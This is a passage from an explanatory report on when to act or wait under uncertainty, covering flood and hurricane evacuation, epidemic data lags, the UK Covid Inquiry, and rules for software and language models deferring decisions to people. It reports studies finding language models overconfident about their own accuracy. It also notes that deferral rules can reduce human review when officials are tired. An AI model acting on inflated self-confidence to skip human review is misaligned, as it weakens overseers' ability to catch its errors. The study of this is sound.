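Rearranging this shows that the officer should order the evacuation now instead of an hour later if the probability is above C / (C + dL). But if the delay would remove nearly all the protection, a late evacuation is pointless, and the threshold returns to C/L.

| Share of preventable harm lost by waiting an hour | Probability above which to order now |
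|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 6.7% |

An officer deciding whether to evacuate can reasonably wait at a 50 per cent risk if most of the night is left, but should order the evacuation at 12 per cent if only minutes are left.

Real forecasts rarely remove all uncertainty, which lowers the value of waiting. Suppose the next run has a one-in-three chance of giving 80 per cent and a two-in-three chance of giving 5 per cent, which averages 30 per cent. The officer would evacuate at 80 per cent and stay put at 5 per cent, accepting a small chance of disaster. Even if waiting the hour lost no protection, it would save only about $0.7 million, and it is worthwhile only if d is below about 4 per cent. If the last run before the road floods will instead give either 50 or 10 per cent, the officer will evacuate either way, because both are above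 6.7 per cent, so that run has no value for the decision even if it improves the forecast.

An officer who receives a forecast every hour faces the choice again each time. The best rule is to act as soon as acting costs no more, on average, than waiting for the next forecast and then making the best available choice. Let Xₜ be the information available at time t, A(Xₜ) the average cost of acting on it, and W(Xₜ) the average cost of waiting. The officer should act at the first t for which

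A(Xₜ) ≤ W(Xₜ), where W(Xₜ) = E[ min{ A(Xₜ₊₁), W(Xₜ₊₁) } | Xₜ ]

The E stands for an average over all the forecasts that could come next, given what the officer knows now. The cost of waiting at one hour depends on the cost of waiting at the next, so the calculation has to start at the last moment when an evacuation still works. Waiting at that point means accepting the risk of a flood, so W equals pL and the rule is the cost-loss rule. From there the officer can work out the best choice for each earlier hour, back to the present.

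In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr present backward induction, which works backward from the last possible decision, as the way to find the best moment to act in theory. They consider it unrealistic in most real emergencies because nobody can say precisely how the forecasts will evolve or how much harm delay and false alarms will cause. They propose a simpler "information forecast", which estimates how much better the weather forecast will be in six or twelve hours. Officials can then at least compare the likely improvement with the protection lost while waiting for it.

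### Acting in stages

So far the officer has had to choose between a full evacuation and nothing. Suppose that for $0.5 million the county can open shelters, send buses and wake the care homes, whose residents need the most time. With that done, an hour's delay costs only 5 per cent of the protection instead of 50 per cent. If the next run will settle the question, the average costs at a 30 per cent forecast are:

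- $4 million for evacuating everyone now
- $10.2 million for waiting without preparing
- $2.6 million for preparing now and then deciding

Preparing is the cheapest option when the probability is between about 2 and 50 per cent. Because 2 per cent is well below the 6.7 per cent threshold for evacuating, a county can start preparing earlier and on weaker evidence than it would need to evacuate.

Reversible measures work in a similar way. If the officer could start the full evacuation and turn people back after an hour for a total of $1 million, the average cost would be $1.9 million, because the county would pay the full $4 million only if the flood was coming. Few measures are completely reversible, though. Cancelling the order doesn't undo any harm to a frail patient moved at night, and residents who are turned back may be slower to leave next time.

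The comparison also depends on whether the harm from waiting can be undone. A government can lift a school closure after two weeks if it proves unnecessary, though students will have lost two weeks of schooling, but it cannot undo the infections that occur during a two-week delay.

### Why growing epidemics look smaller than they are

In an epidemic, new evidence arrives every day, but late and incomplete. Parag and colleagues, whose cost formula gives the general action threshold, also studied how long officials must wait to reach it. In their framework, a government should act at the first time t* when the probability that action is needed, given the data so far, reaches the threshold. How quickly the probability rises depends on the quality of the data.

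Let r be the daily growth rate of infections, ρ the share of infections that health services report and τ the number of days before a report arrives. Infections grow as Iₜ = I₀eʳᵗ. Today's reported cases are the share ρ of the infections τ days ago, so

Cₜ = ρ e⁻ʳᵗᵃᵘ Iₜ, where "rtau" in the exponent stands for r × τ

Suppose a government plans to act when daily infections reach some level a, but it can see only cases. The case count reaches a later than infections did, by

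lag in growth = (1/r) ln(1/ρ) + τ

The first term is the time infections take to grow by a factor of 1/ρ, after which the reported share alone is as large as a. If infections double every three days, r is about 0.23. If one infection in eight is reported, infections must double three times, which takes nine days. A reporting delay of seven days brings the total lag to 16 days. Infections grow about 40-fold in that time, so a government that meant to act at 1,000 infections a day would act at about 40,000.

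When infections are falling, the two errors work against each other. Under-reporting brings the case count below the level too early, and the reporting delay keeps it above the level too long:

gap in decline = (1/|r|) ln(1/ρ) − τ

If infections halve every three days and the other figures stay the same, the gap is 9 − 7 = 2 days. Cases drop below the level two days before infections do, so a government that follows the case count would lift its measures while infections are still about 1.6 times as high as intended.

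The lag is the full 16 days only if a government compares raw case counts with a threshold meant for infections. If officials knew that one infection in eight was reported, they could act at 125 cases instead of 1,000, which would cut nine days from the lag and leave the seven-day delay. Early in an outbreak they usually don't know this, and Parag and colleagues assume that both the reported share and the delay are unknown.

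Officials can also watch the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1. To compare the evidence about R in different phases, the researchers used Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a quantity. The fraction of the true infections' information that reported cases provide equals the average share of past infections that were reported, with each day weighted by the total infectiousness in the population.

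Estimating R is harder while an epidemic is growing, because most infections are then recent and recent infections are the least reported. Suppose reports have come in for all infections from two weeks ago, 60 per cent of last week's and 20 per cent of this week's. If infectiousness doubles every week, the three weeks have weights of 1, 2 and 4, and the reported cases carry 43 per cent of the information that complete reporting would give. If it halves every week, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, and the figure is 77 per cent. Estimating the growth rate r instead of R does not help, because the noise removes exactly the same share of the information.

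The researchers then simulated 1,000 epidemics with the characteristics of COVID-19, in which health services reported an average of 38 per cent of infections and reports took an average of 10.8 days. At every alert level they tried, case counts lagged more than six times as long when the epidemic was growing as when it was declining. The share of the available information about R that the cases carried was about a third as large during growth as during decline.

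In a last test, an algorithm used weekly reviews of the costs of acting and not acting to decide when to start and end a lockdown. The researchers ran it once with perfect data and once with realistic data. The realistic data delayed the start of the lockdown by two to four weeks but its end by less than a week. For a disease with the characteristics of Ebola, which spreads more slowly, the delays were four to five weeks at the start and one to two at the end.

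They therefore argue that governments may need to act proactively while an epidemic is growing, even if this causes more false alarms, but can safely wait for data before relaxing measures. They also recommend concentrating spending on rapid tests and data sharing in the growth phase, collecting data locally, where outbreaks first become visible, and looking for earlier signals in animals or online searches. Wastewater and genetic sequencing data may also help, but the researchers expect the same imbalance to return if those data are also late and incomplete.

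Their formulas alone do not establish that a government should lower its threshold, which depends only on costs. Noisy data reduce the value of waiting. If infections double every three days, waiting a week multiplies them by about five, and the week's case counts add comparatively little information. A government therefore has reason to act at a lower probability than it would if reliable data were a day away. The argument is stronger for measures that a government can soon lift than for a long lockdown. The simulations also assume that everyone mixes with everyone else and that there is only one measure to switch on or off, so the number of weeks would differ in a real country.

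Waiting can also remove options. In Pisaneschi and colleagues' model of Italy's first wave, when the government acted late or too few people complied, the only policy left was one that let hospitals overflow. With a weight of 0.42 on economic and social costs, even prompt action eliminated the virus only if more than 80 per cent of people complied, and hospitals overflowed if fewer than 70 per cent did.

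### The United Kingdom in March 2020

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry, examined a real decision of this kind. Its second report, published in November 2025, judged the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late". According to the inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the UK government first tried only to slow the spread of the virus, and testing capacity was too small to show how far it had already spread. By 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated and that the plan could overwhelm hospitals.

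On 16 March, the government asked people to isolate if they had symptoms, to quarantine with their households and to keep their distance from others. It imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. It also found that if the voluntary measures had started sooner, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. This supports acting in stages, since early mild measures can remove the need for severe ones later.

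The Inquiry's report estimates that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48 per cent. The Inquiry calculated the number of deaths from the percentage, which came from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* dates the modelling to 2021. The report does not suggest that an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's total pandemic toll of 227,000 deaths, because too many later events affected it.

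The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson criticised the number, arguing that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, partly agreed. In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, he objected to the executive summary's statement that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. He also confirmed with Ferguson that the modelled scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures a week earlier, although the summary attributed the whole effect to the lockdown.

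In a reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed to the main report's wording, that an earlier lockdown "could have" saved these lives. Connah stood by the finding on timing, which rested on all the evidence rather than one model, and promised stronger checks on statistics in later summaries.

The regulator's second point matters more to the question of waiting than the choice of verb does. If both steps are taken a week earlier, the voluntary measures begin on 9 March, four days before the date by which the Inquiry considers that the danger was clear. The figure of 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the deaths caused by the whole delay, and the number caused by ignoring evidence that ministers already had would be smaller. The estimate still shows how many deaths a week's delay can cause, and the government could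 have known in early March that its tests were missing most infections.

Other critics doubt that the lockdown itself reversed the epidemic. Wood, Wit and colleagues point out that deaths and intensive-care occupancy had peaked by 10 April, earlier than policymakers expected. Because people die weeks after they catch the virus, this suggests that infections were already falling at about the time the lockdown began. Simmons, writing in The Spectator while the hearings were under way, cited phone-location data showing that people took precautions before the order, and noted that deaths followed a similar course in Sweden. If these critics are right, the legal order mattered less than the Inquiry believed. But their evidence doesn't support waiting, because it also implies that an earlier clear warning would have led people to reduce infections sooner.

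The Inquiry praised the speed and quality of the advice from SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, but found that it was less useful because ministers had not clearly stated their objectives. A modeller can estimate how many more people will die if a lockdown starts a week later, but only ministers can decide whether the delay is justified. The BBC reported that Hallett found the scientists had at first underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and advised delaying restrictions until nearer the peak. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, accused the Inquiry of "rewriting history" and said that experts had "advised us to do almost nothing".

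Poor data help to explain the delay in March, but less so the delays that autumn, when testing was far better. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in England in late September or early October could have shortened or even avoided the national lockdown of 5 November. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions, but did not start a two-week lockdown until 23 October. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Officials who had the evidence and still waited were probably hoping to avoid the consequences of acting, and better surveillance would not have helped them much.

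### Hurricanes and the last moment to evacuate

Hurricane forecasts improve steadily as a storm approaches, but the time needed to evacuate a city hardly changes. Officials who need 48 hours to clear a coast must decide using the forecast available 48 hours ahead, even though later forecasts will be better. In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center's official Atlantic forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 162 nautical miles (300 kilometres) five days ahead, 53 (99 kilometres) two days ahead and 20 (37 kilometres) 12 hours ahead. These figures come from the centre's yearly check of its own forecasts, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

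Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, calculated false alarm rates using a model of storm movement built from historical tracks. Officials who want at most a 10 per cent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes must accept that at least 76 per cent of their evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90 per cent in some places. Regnier also estimated that cutting the time needed to decide from 72 to 48 hours for major population centres would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs.

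The value of waiting differs from place to place, as an example from Regnier and Harr shows. A hurricane is due to arrive in 36 hours at Category 3, on a scale that runs to 5, and the chance of hurricane-force winds is 30 per cent. If the threatened city is Miami, the forecast will not improve much for at least 12 hours, so the mayor may as well order the evacuation now. If it is Norfolk, Virginia, the forecast will improve dramatically within 6 to 12 hours, as it becomes clear whether the storm will turn away from the coast, so the mayor could wait 12 hours and order a faster evacuation if the storm does not turn.

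Regnier and Harr found that shortening preparations did little to reduce false alarms until they took less than about 40 hours. Their model used only historical tracks and, as they admit, had very little skill. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, repeated the analysis with the National Hurricane Center's real forecasts from 2014 to 2018. For decisions 48 to 72 hours ahead in some regions, every six hours cut from the lead time could reduce the false-alarm rate by more than 10 per cent. Better forecasts probably explain the difference, since a good forecaster learns something from six more hours even when the storm is still far out at sea.

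### What AI hurricane forecasts change

AI models have improved hurricane forecasts at the lead times when officials make evacuation decisions. The National Hurricane Center began using them in 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes this model, which learns from past weather and nearly 5,000 historical storms instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain that usually takes about a decade. The model now produces 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm, up from 50 in 2025, which gives officials better estimates of unlikely but dangerous outcomes.

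The DeepMind model's gain over the official forecast is smaller, because human forecasters already combine the best models and now use this one too. Cangialosi and colleagues found that its track forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season were slightly more accurate than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and that in the eastern Pacific they were more accurate from 48 to 120 hours ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that by 6 September 2026 the model's track forecasts were as much as 30 per cent better than the official ones five days ahead, but its forecasts of storm strength only matched them. Most of the 2026 evidence probably comes from the Pacific, since the Atlantic had no hurricane until October.

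Some of the people who checked the model also helped to develop it. James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, and two of the staff who wrote the 2025 report co-authored the Nature paper. But their comparisons are easy to repeat because the forecasts and the storms' actual tracks are on record.

In October 2025 the National Hurricane Center forecast that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5 while it was still a Category 1 storm, the first time the centre had made that forecast for a storm so weak. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that the DeepMind model gave forecasters unusually high confidence about three days before Melissa struck Jamaica. Before AI models, the centre tended to raise its strength forecasts step by step as a storm grew, so they often lagged behind the storm, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center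 bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Each increase gave mayors a reason to wait for the next forecast.

A year later, the forecasters relied on the DeepMind model starting with their first advisory on Hurricane Isaias. Conventional models at first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, and mostly forecast a weaker storm. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reported that the DeepMind model forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and that Isaias came ashore there, near Destin, as a Category 2 hurricane. Waiting for the models to agree would have left Florida less time to prepare. Both examples are successes chosen in hindsight, though, and forecasters at the centre and at Google have warned against judging a model by a single storm.

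An accurate forecast can still be hard to act on if it changes direction every six hours. Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in early September 2026, after its forecast track had moved well to the east over three days. Local 10 reported that the DeepMind model had the lowest average error for Lowell but jumped about before settling on the eastward trend. The official forecast moved east gradually, and Franklin judged that it found the right track sooner. Michael Brennan, the centre's director, told KSL that the AI models had been more consistent than the physics-based ones during Isaias, so AI forecasts do not always jump about.

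Steady forecasts help officials, who don't want to order an evacuation at noon and cancel it at six. The centre accepts some loss of accuracy for this consistency. But when a forecaster holds back half of a shift until the next run confirms it, the forecaster has chosen on the mayor's behalf to wait for more evidence. If the official track has moved east three times in a row, a fourth move east is more likely than a move back. A mayor with a day to spare can wait for the next forecast, but one who must decide now should ask the forecaster where the track would be if none of the shift had been held back.

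The DeepMind model's scenarios could also help leaders decide whether to wait, much as Regnier and Harr suggested. If most of the 1,000 scenarios stay close together for the next 12 hours and then split into those that turn out to sea and those that strike the coast, the next two forecasts probably won't help much. If they split within six hours, one more forecast may show which path the storm will take. Forecasters would first have to check whether the scenarios accurately predict when the uncertainty ends, as well as where the storm goes. They can't yet do this by examining how the model works. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, told KJZZ that forecasters don't know why it gets a forecast right or wrong.

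Molina and Rudik (2023) estimated that improvements in hurricane forecasts since 2007 had cut the total cost of each hurricane by 18 per cent, or billions of dollars per storm. With an extra day of accuracy, officials can keep their evacuation deadline and avoid more unnecessary evacuations, or they can keep the same rate of false alarms and give people an extra day to leave. A poor district where many households have no car may gain more from the extra day, while a city that evacuates by motorway in a few hours may gain more from fewer false alarms. Some officials may also be tempted to use the more accurate track forecast to evacuate a shorter stretch of coast, which saves money but leaves people at risk if a storm lands just outside it.

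## When a system should pass a decision to a person

When a levee may fail, the duty officer can evacuate at once or wait for another forecast. Software that monitors the levee can make the same choice or wake the officer to decide. A deferral rule determines when it should wake the officer. If the software refers too many cases, the officer gets no sleep and phone calls use up part of the time left to act. If it refers too few, it makes mistakes that a person would have caught.

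### From the reject option to learning to defer

In 1957 C. K. Chow studied this problem in machines that recognise written characters, and in 1970 he published the standard rule. It lets a classifier decline to answer when an answer is likely to be wrong, which is called the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for a yes-or-no question. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier answers yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no when it is below c, and declines in between. When c is 0.2, for example, it answers yes above 80 per cent and no below 20 per cent. The exact probability matters only near these limits, since 88 and 96 per cent both lead to a yes.

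This version of the rule does not suit a levee, because it gives both kinds of error the same cost. At a 19 per cent chance of a flood, the software would decide that nobody needs to leave, although the county's action threshold is 6.7 per cent. The limits change once the county's own costs are included. Suppose that asking costs $0.5 million in lost time and that the person asked always finds the right answer. The county then pays for an evacuation only when a flood is coming, so asking costs an average of $(0.5 + 4p) million, where p is the chance of a flood. That is cheaper than evacuating without asking when p is below 87.5 per cent, and cheaper than staying put when p is above 0.9 per cent. The software should hand over almost every decision between these limits.

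Officials make mistakes, and Chow's rule does not account for them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced a method that does, called learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly*. Their model can either make a prediction or pass the case to a person, and its training counts the model's errors in the cases it decides and the person's errors in the cases it passes on. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the person's expected error is the same in every case.

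One example is a model that looks for skin cancer and is inaccurate for melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, it would pass these uncertain cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. If the doctor knows another illness well, the model should pass on cases of that illness even when it is fairly confident. In tests on partly simulated data, taking the doctor's accuracy into account made the combined decisions more accurate and less biased than the reject option did.

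*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train a system to pass cases to an expert, using samples of the expert's decisions. The ideal rule passes a case on when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as that of the model's best answer. A flood service would therefore need to know which cases its officials are good at. A local officer may know that one culvert always blocks with leaves, yet be no better than the software at predicting rain. Evacuation decisions are so rare that an agency would have to collect most of its samples from exercises or replays of past storms.

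### The cost of asking and the cost of waiting

Even a better judge is not always worth asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple rule that includes the cost of the question. Let s be the system's chance of being right, M the cost of a mistake and a the cost of asking. Acting alone costs (1 − s)M on average, and asking costs a. The system should escalate when

s < 1 − a / M

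If a mistake does four times as much harm as asking a person, the system should act alone only when its accuracy is above 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. Any bias in the system's estimate of its own accuracy shifts this threshold by the same amount, so software that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will act alone whenever its true accuracy is above 65 per cent. The average harm rises with the size of the bias, whether the system is too confident or too cautious.

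This rule treats the person as always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. If h is the reviewer's chance of being right, asking costs a + (1 − h)M, and the system should escalate when

s < h − a / M

With the same losses and a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold falls from 75 to 65 per cent. Shaikh's small model can hand over at any point, so its choice is like that of an officer who gets a new forecast every hour, and backward induction gives the best rule here too. The main result is that avoidable loss depends on how well calibrated the model's estimate of its own success is. The most damaging failure is a wrong answer held with high confidence, because the rule then doesn't trigger a handover.

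In an emergency, asking also takes time. If each minute of delay costs w and an answer takes t minutes, the system should escalate when

s < h − (a + wt) / M

Solving for t gives the longest review that is still worth having:

t < ((h − s)M − a) / w

Suppose, using invented figures, that the system errs in 10 per cent of cases and the official in 4 per cent. An error costs $60 million, each ten minutes of delay costs $1 million, and the call itself costs almost nothing. Review then prevents an average loss of 0.06 × $60 million = $3.6 million. Delay costs $0.1 million a minute, so review is worthwhile for at most 36 minutes, after which the default action should apply. The table shows how this limit changes when one figure changes, with costs in millions of dollars.

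| Situation | System errs | Official errs | Cost of an error | Cost of ten minutes | Longest worthwhile review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 10% | 4% | 60 | 1 | 36 minutes |
| The official is tired | 10% | 8% | 60 | 1 | 12 minutes |
| The water is rising faster | 10% | 4% | 60 | 3 | 12 minutes |
| The case is unusually hard for the system | 30% | 4% | 60 | 1 | 156 minutes |
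| All the errors are false alarms | 10% | 4% | 4 | 1 | 2.4 minutes |
| The official is no better than the system | 10% | 10% | 60 | 1 | None |

Most errors by software with a low action threshold will be unnecessary warnings, so the false-alarm row matters for it. When an official takes five minutes to cancel a $4 million evacuation, the review costs the county more, on average, than it saves. A slow review makes more sense when the software has recommended against a warning and the risk is a missed emergency.

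The formula uses a known review time, but usually nobody knows whether the official will answer at all. The minutes already spent waiting are lost either way, so whether to keep waiting depends on the chance of an answer in the next minute. That minute costs $0.1 million and an answer is worth $3.6 million, so waiting is worthwhile only while the chance is above 1 in 36. If the officials in an agency's records who answered at all did so within eight minutes, the default action should take effect after eight. The deadline must also fall inside the intervention window, which for the county is only twenty minutes.

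The same calculation applies when the duty officer considers waking the county's emergency director. If the director errs in 3 per cent of cases, a second review saves only $0.6 million on average, which justifies a delay of at most six minutes. A chain of three or four approvals can therefore cost more than it saves, even if each person errs slightly less often than the one before. The calculation does not apply to decisions that only the director has the legal power to make.

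*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California. An early version chose once between deciding alone and handing the decision to its user and waiting, and it failed badly. The researchers learned from this that the assistants needed to plan a sequence of steps, in which control could pass back and forth and the assistant could delay a decision, for example by telling the other participants that a meeting would start late. The new version ran around the clock for months and made thousands of choices about who should decide.

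An emergency agency can also gain time for review by starting preparations early. In the county's case, opening shelters and sending buses while the official decides cuts the harm from each minute of delay to a tenth, so the longest worthwhile review becomes ten times as long.

### When many alarms reach few officials

On a stormy night, one duty officer may receive alarms from a dozen streams, and attention to one delays the rest. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) analyze when a language model should send doubtful answers to a queue of experts. The best rule compares the expected loss from the model's error with the loss from adding one more case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. As the queue grows, a case needs a higher chance of model error to be worth passing on, and when the queue is full the model has to answer by itself.

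Suppose each review takes ten minutes and the other figures are those of the 36-minute illustration. If three alarms are already waiting, a fourth would get its answer after 40 minutes, so the system should use the default action instead. If only two are waiting, a third would get its answer after 30 minutes, which would save $0.6 million. But if another alarm then joins the queue, it has to wait ten minutes longer, which costs $1 million. When more alarms are likely, the system should therefore not send the third one to a person.

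The model's reliability at each level of confidence is unknown at first, and Saketos and colleagues point out that the system gets feedback only on cases an expert has reviewed. If it overestimates its accuracy on one kind of case, it stops sending those cases for review and the error is never corrected. Their algorithm avoids this by using the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence, so it sends more cases to experts at the start. Flood agencies have an advantage because they can see whether a flood occurred even if nobody reviewed the alarm.

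*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) examines the order in which one person should answer questions from several AI agents. Each agent can look for missing information itself, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on the answer. The researchers proved that no ranking based on each task alone is always best, because the right order depends on everything else that is waiting. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, because the answer may arrive while it works, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In 864 simulated cases, their method cost 18 to 31 per cent less on average than three common rules for when to ask.

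Flood software could likewise ask a person early whether a road is passable, calculate evacuation times for other routes while it waits, and cancel the question if a traffic camera supplies the answer. However, Wang and colleagues' model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, which becomes less plausible as the night goes on.

Most deferral rules treat an expert's accuracy as constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 was typical. They simulated experts whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls with every further case, in one example from 90 per cent to a peak of 100 and then towards 70. Their system counts the cases it has passed on and takes the expert's likely fatigue into account. On several image-recognition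 tasks, it was more accurate than fixed-rule methods that passed the experts the same share of cases.

People tire in different ways, so Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, designed a system that also uses an expert's recent record to decide when to defer to them. They cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.74 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. They tested their system on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tires over the working week. The chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one was 0.837, compared with 0.792 under a fixed rule. The benefit in a real hospital would probably be smaller, because the researchers exaggerated the simulated decline to make the methods easier to compare.

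An emergency agency rarely has enough real cases to measure how well an official is performing on a given shift. Hours on duty and the number of alarms already handled are more practical signs of fatigue. Mou and colleagues also note that a system that has stopped consulting a tired expert can't detect when the expert has recovered, so it should still consult them occasionally.

Rules of this kind pass on fewer cases when officials are tired or overloaded, which is likely in the worst disasters, so human oversight would shrink when the decisions matter most. Mou and colleagues see this risk if the model makes errors, and want experts to keep the power to override it. The rules also assume a fixed number of officials, but an agency can change that number. If the queue is regularly too long for a review to be worthwhile, the agency can use the same calculation to work out what a second person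 on call would save.

Some tools for emergency call centres use uncertainty to direct people's attention and leave every decision to them. *TRIDENT* (2025) describes a design for callers with Caribbean accents, which speech recognition often handles poorly. A call moves up the queue if the software has low confidence in its transcript and the caller's voice shows distress. Since some callers report a serious emergency calmly, the design also takes account of what they say. A simple deferral rule would send unclear calls to a person whether or not the caller sounded distressed, but it would not set the order in which the dispatcher should answer them.

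In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Facilitated Decision Support System for Emergency Call Takers*, Lee and Byon describe software that reads a live transcript and suggests what kind of incident the caller may be describing. A single wrong suggestion could delay the right response, so the software varies the number and type of suggestions according to the model's uncertainty. They evaluated it on real reports to the 112 police emergency line.

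### Reasons to escalate that a confidence score misses

All these rules are based on how likely the system is to be right. Some cases should go to a person even when that likelihood is high, and in others the system's estimate of it is useless.

A confidence score does not show whether an action can be undone. Software may be 95 per cent sure about both sending buses and opening a gate that floods farmland to relieve the levee, but the agency can recall only the buses. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models for handing over control must account for reversibility, the system's permissions and whether a person is available. In principle, it would be enough to weight errors with the gate more heavily. In practice, it is simpler to list the actions that always need a person, because nobody then has to set a weight for each. Similarly, Scerri and colleagues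 let users forbid their assistants to take particular actions.

A model's confidence score can miss conditions outside its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. In an ambiguous case, the same readings have sometimes led to a flood and sometimes not, and a good confidence score will be low. If the case is unlike anything in the training data, however, the model may give a wrong answer with high confidence. This could happen to a river model trained on floods from heavy rain if a dam bursts upstream or a gauge breaks. The paper describes a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data before it reaches the model. An agency can add such a filter to a model it already has, but it still needs the confidence score to catch ambiguity.

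Combining the results of several models into a single number can hide disagreement between them. If one flood model gives a 5 per cent chance of flooding and another gives 95, the average is 50 per cent, the same as if both had given 50. When the models disagree this much, at least one has probably gone badly wrong, and a hydrologist may notice that it started from the wrong river level. If both give 50, the hydrologist may have nothing to add. Models that agree can still be wrong. Saketos and colleagues note that a language model can give the same wrong answer many times, and flood models that use the same rainfall forecast will share its errors.

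Recent mistakes are a further warning sign. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied records of AI agents working on code and other multi-step tasks. Statistical models predicted an agent's later errors better when they included its earlier ones. One explanation is that a false statement stays in the agent's working record and misleads the agent at the next step. The analysis was exploratory and used no emergency data. If the pattern holds for flood software, two bad readings in one night would justify escalating the next recommendation even if its confidence score was high. Yan and colleagues also penalize every switch of control, so that their system does not return work to the agent after one good step and take it away again after the next error.

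More information cannot settle a conflict of values. Suppose software predicts with 99 per cent confidence that opening the gate will save 300 houses and ruin 40 farms. The forecast may be excellent, but the decision has no correct answer, because it depends on how much the houses and the farms matter and on what the county owes the farmers. Officials can settle some of these conflicts in advance, for example by setting an action threshold. The system should pass the rest to a person, whatever its confidence score.

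### How language models decide when to ask

A flood model with a deferral rule has a threshold that someone chose. A language model will sometimes act and sometimes refer the decision back even without a rule, and its user cannot easily tell where its threshold lies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight models. The tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer.

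In each test, the model first made a prediction, usually with a hint about its likely accuracy, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. It then chose whether to implement the prediction or escalate to a human. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to find the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio for which that threshold would be correct, calculated as 1 / (1 − threshold).

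| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error relative to asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 to 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 to 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 to 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 to 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100 per cent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it was always right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini are from the same family, but their thresholds differ by 38 points. An agency that replaced one with the other could go from reviewing most recommendations to reviewing few without changing its instructions.

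The models also judged their own accuracy poorly. The researchers removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 per cent. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76 to 97 per cent, while their real accuracy averaged between 75 and 80 per cent. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80 per cent was close to its true accuracy of 78 per cent, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

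The researchers then tried to correct this. They treated an error as four times as bad as asking, which made 75 per cent the right threshold. They told the models this ratio, let them reason longer before answering, or did both. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Help given | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
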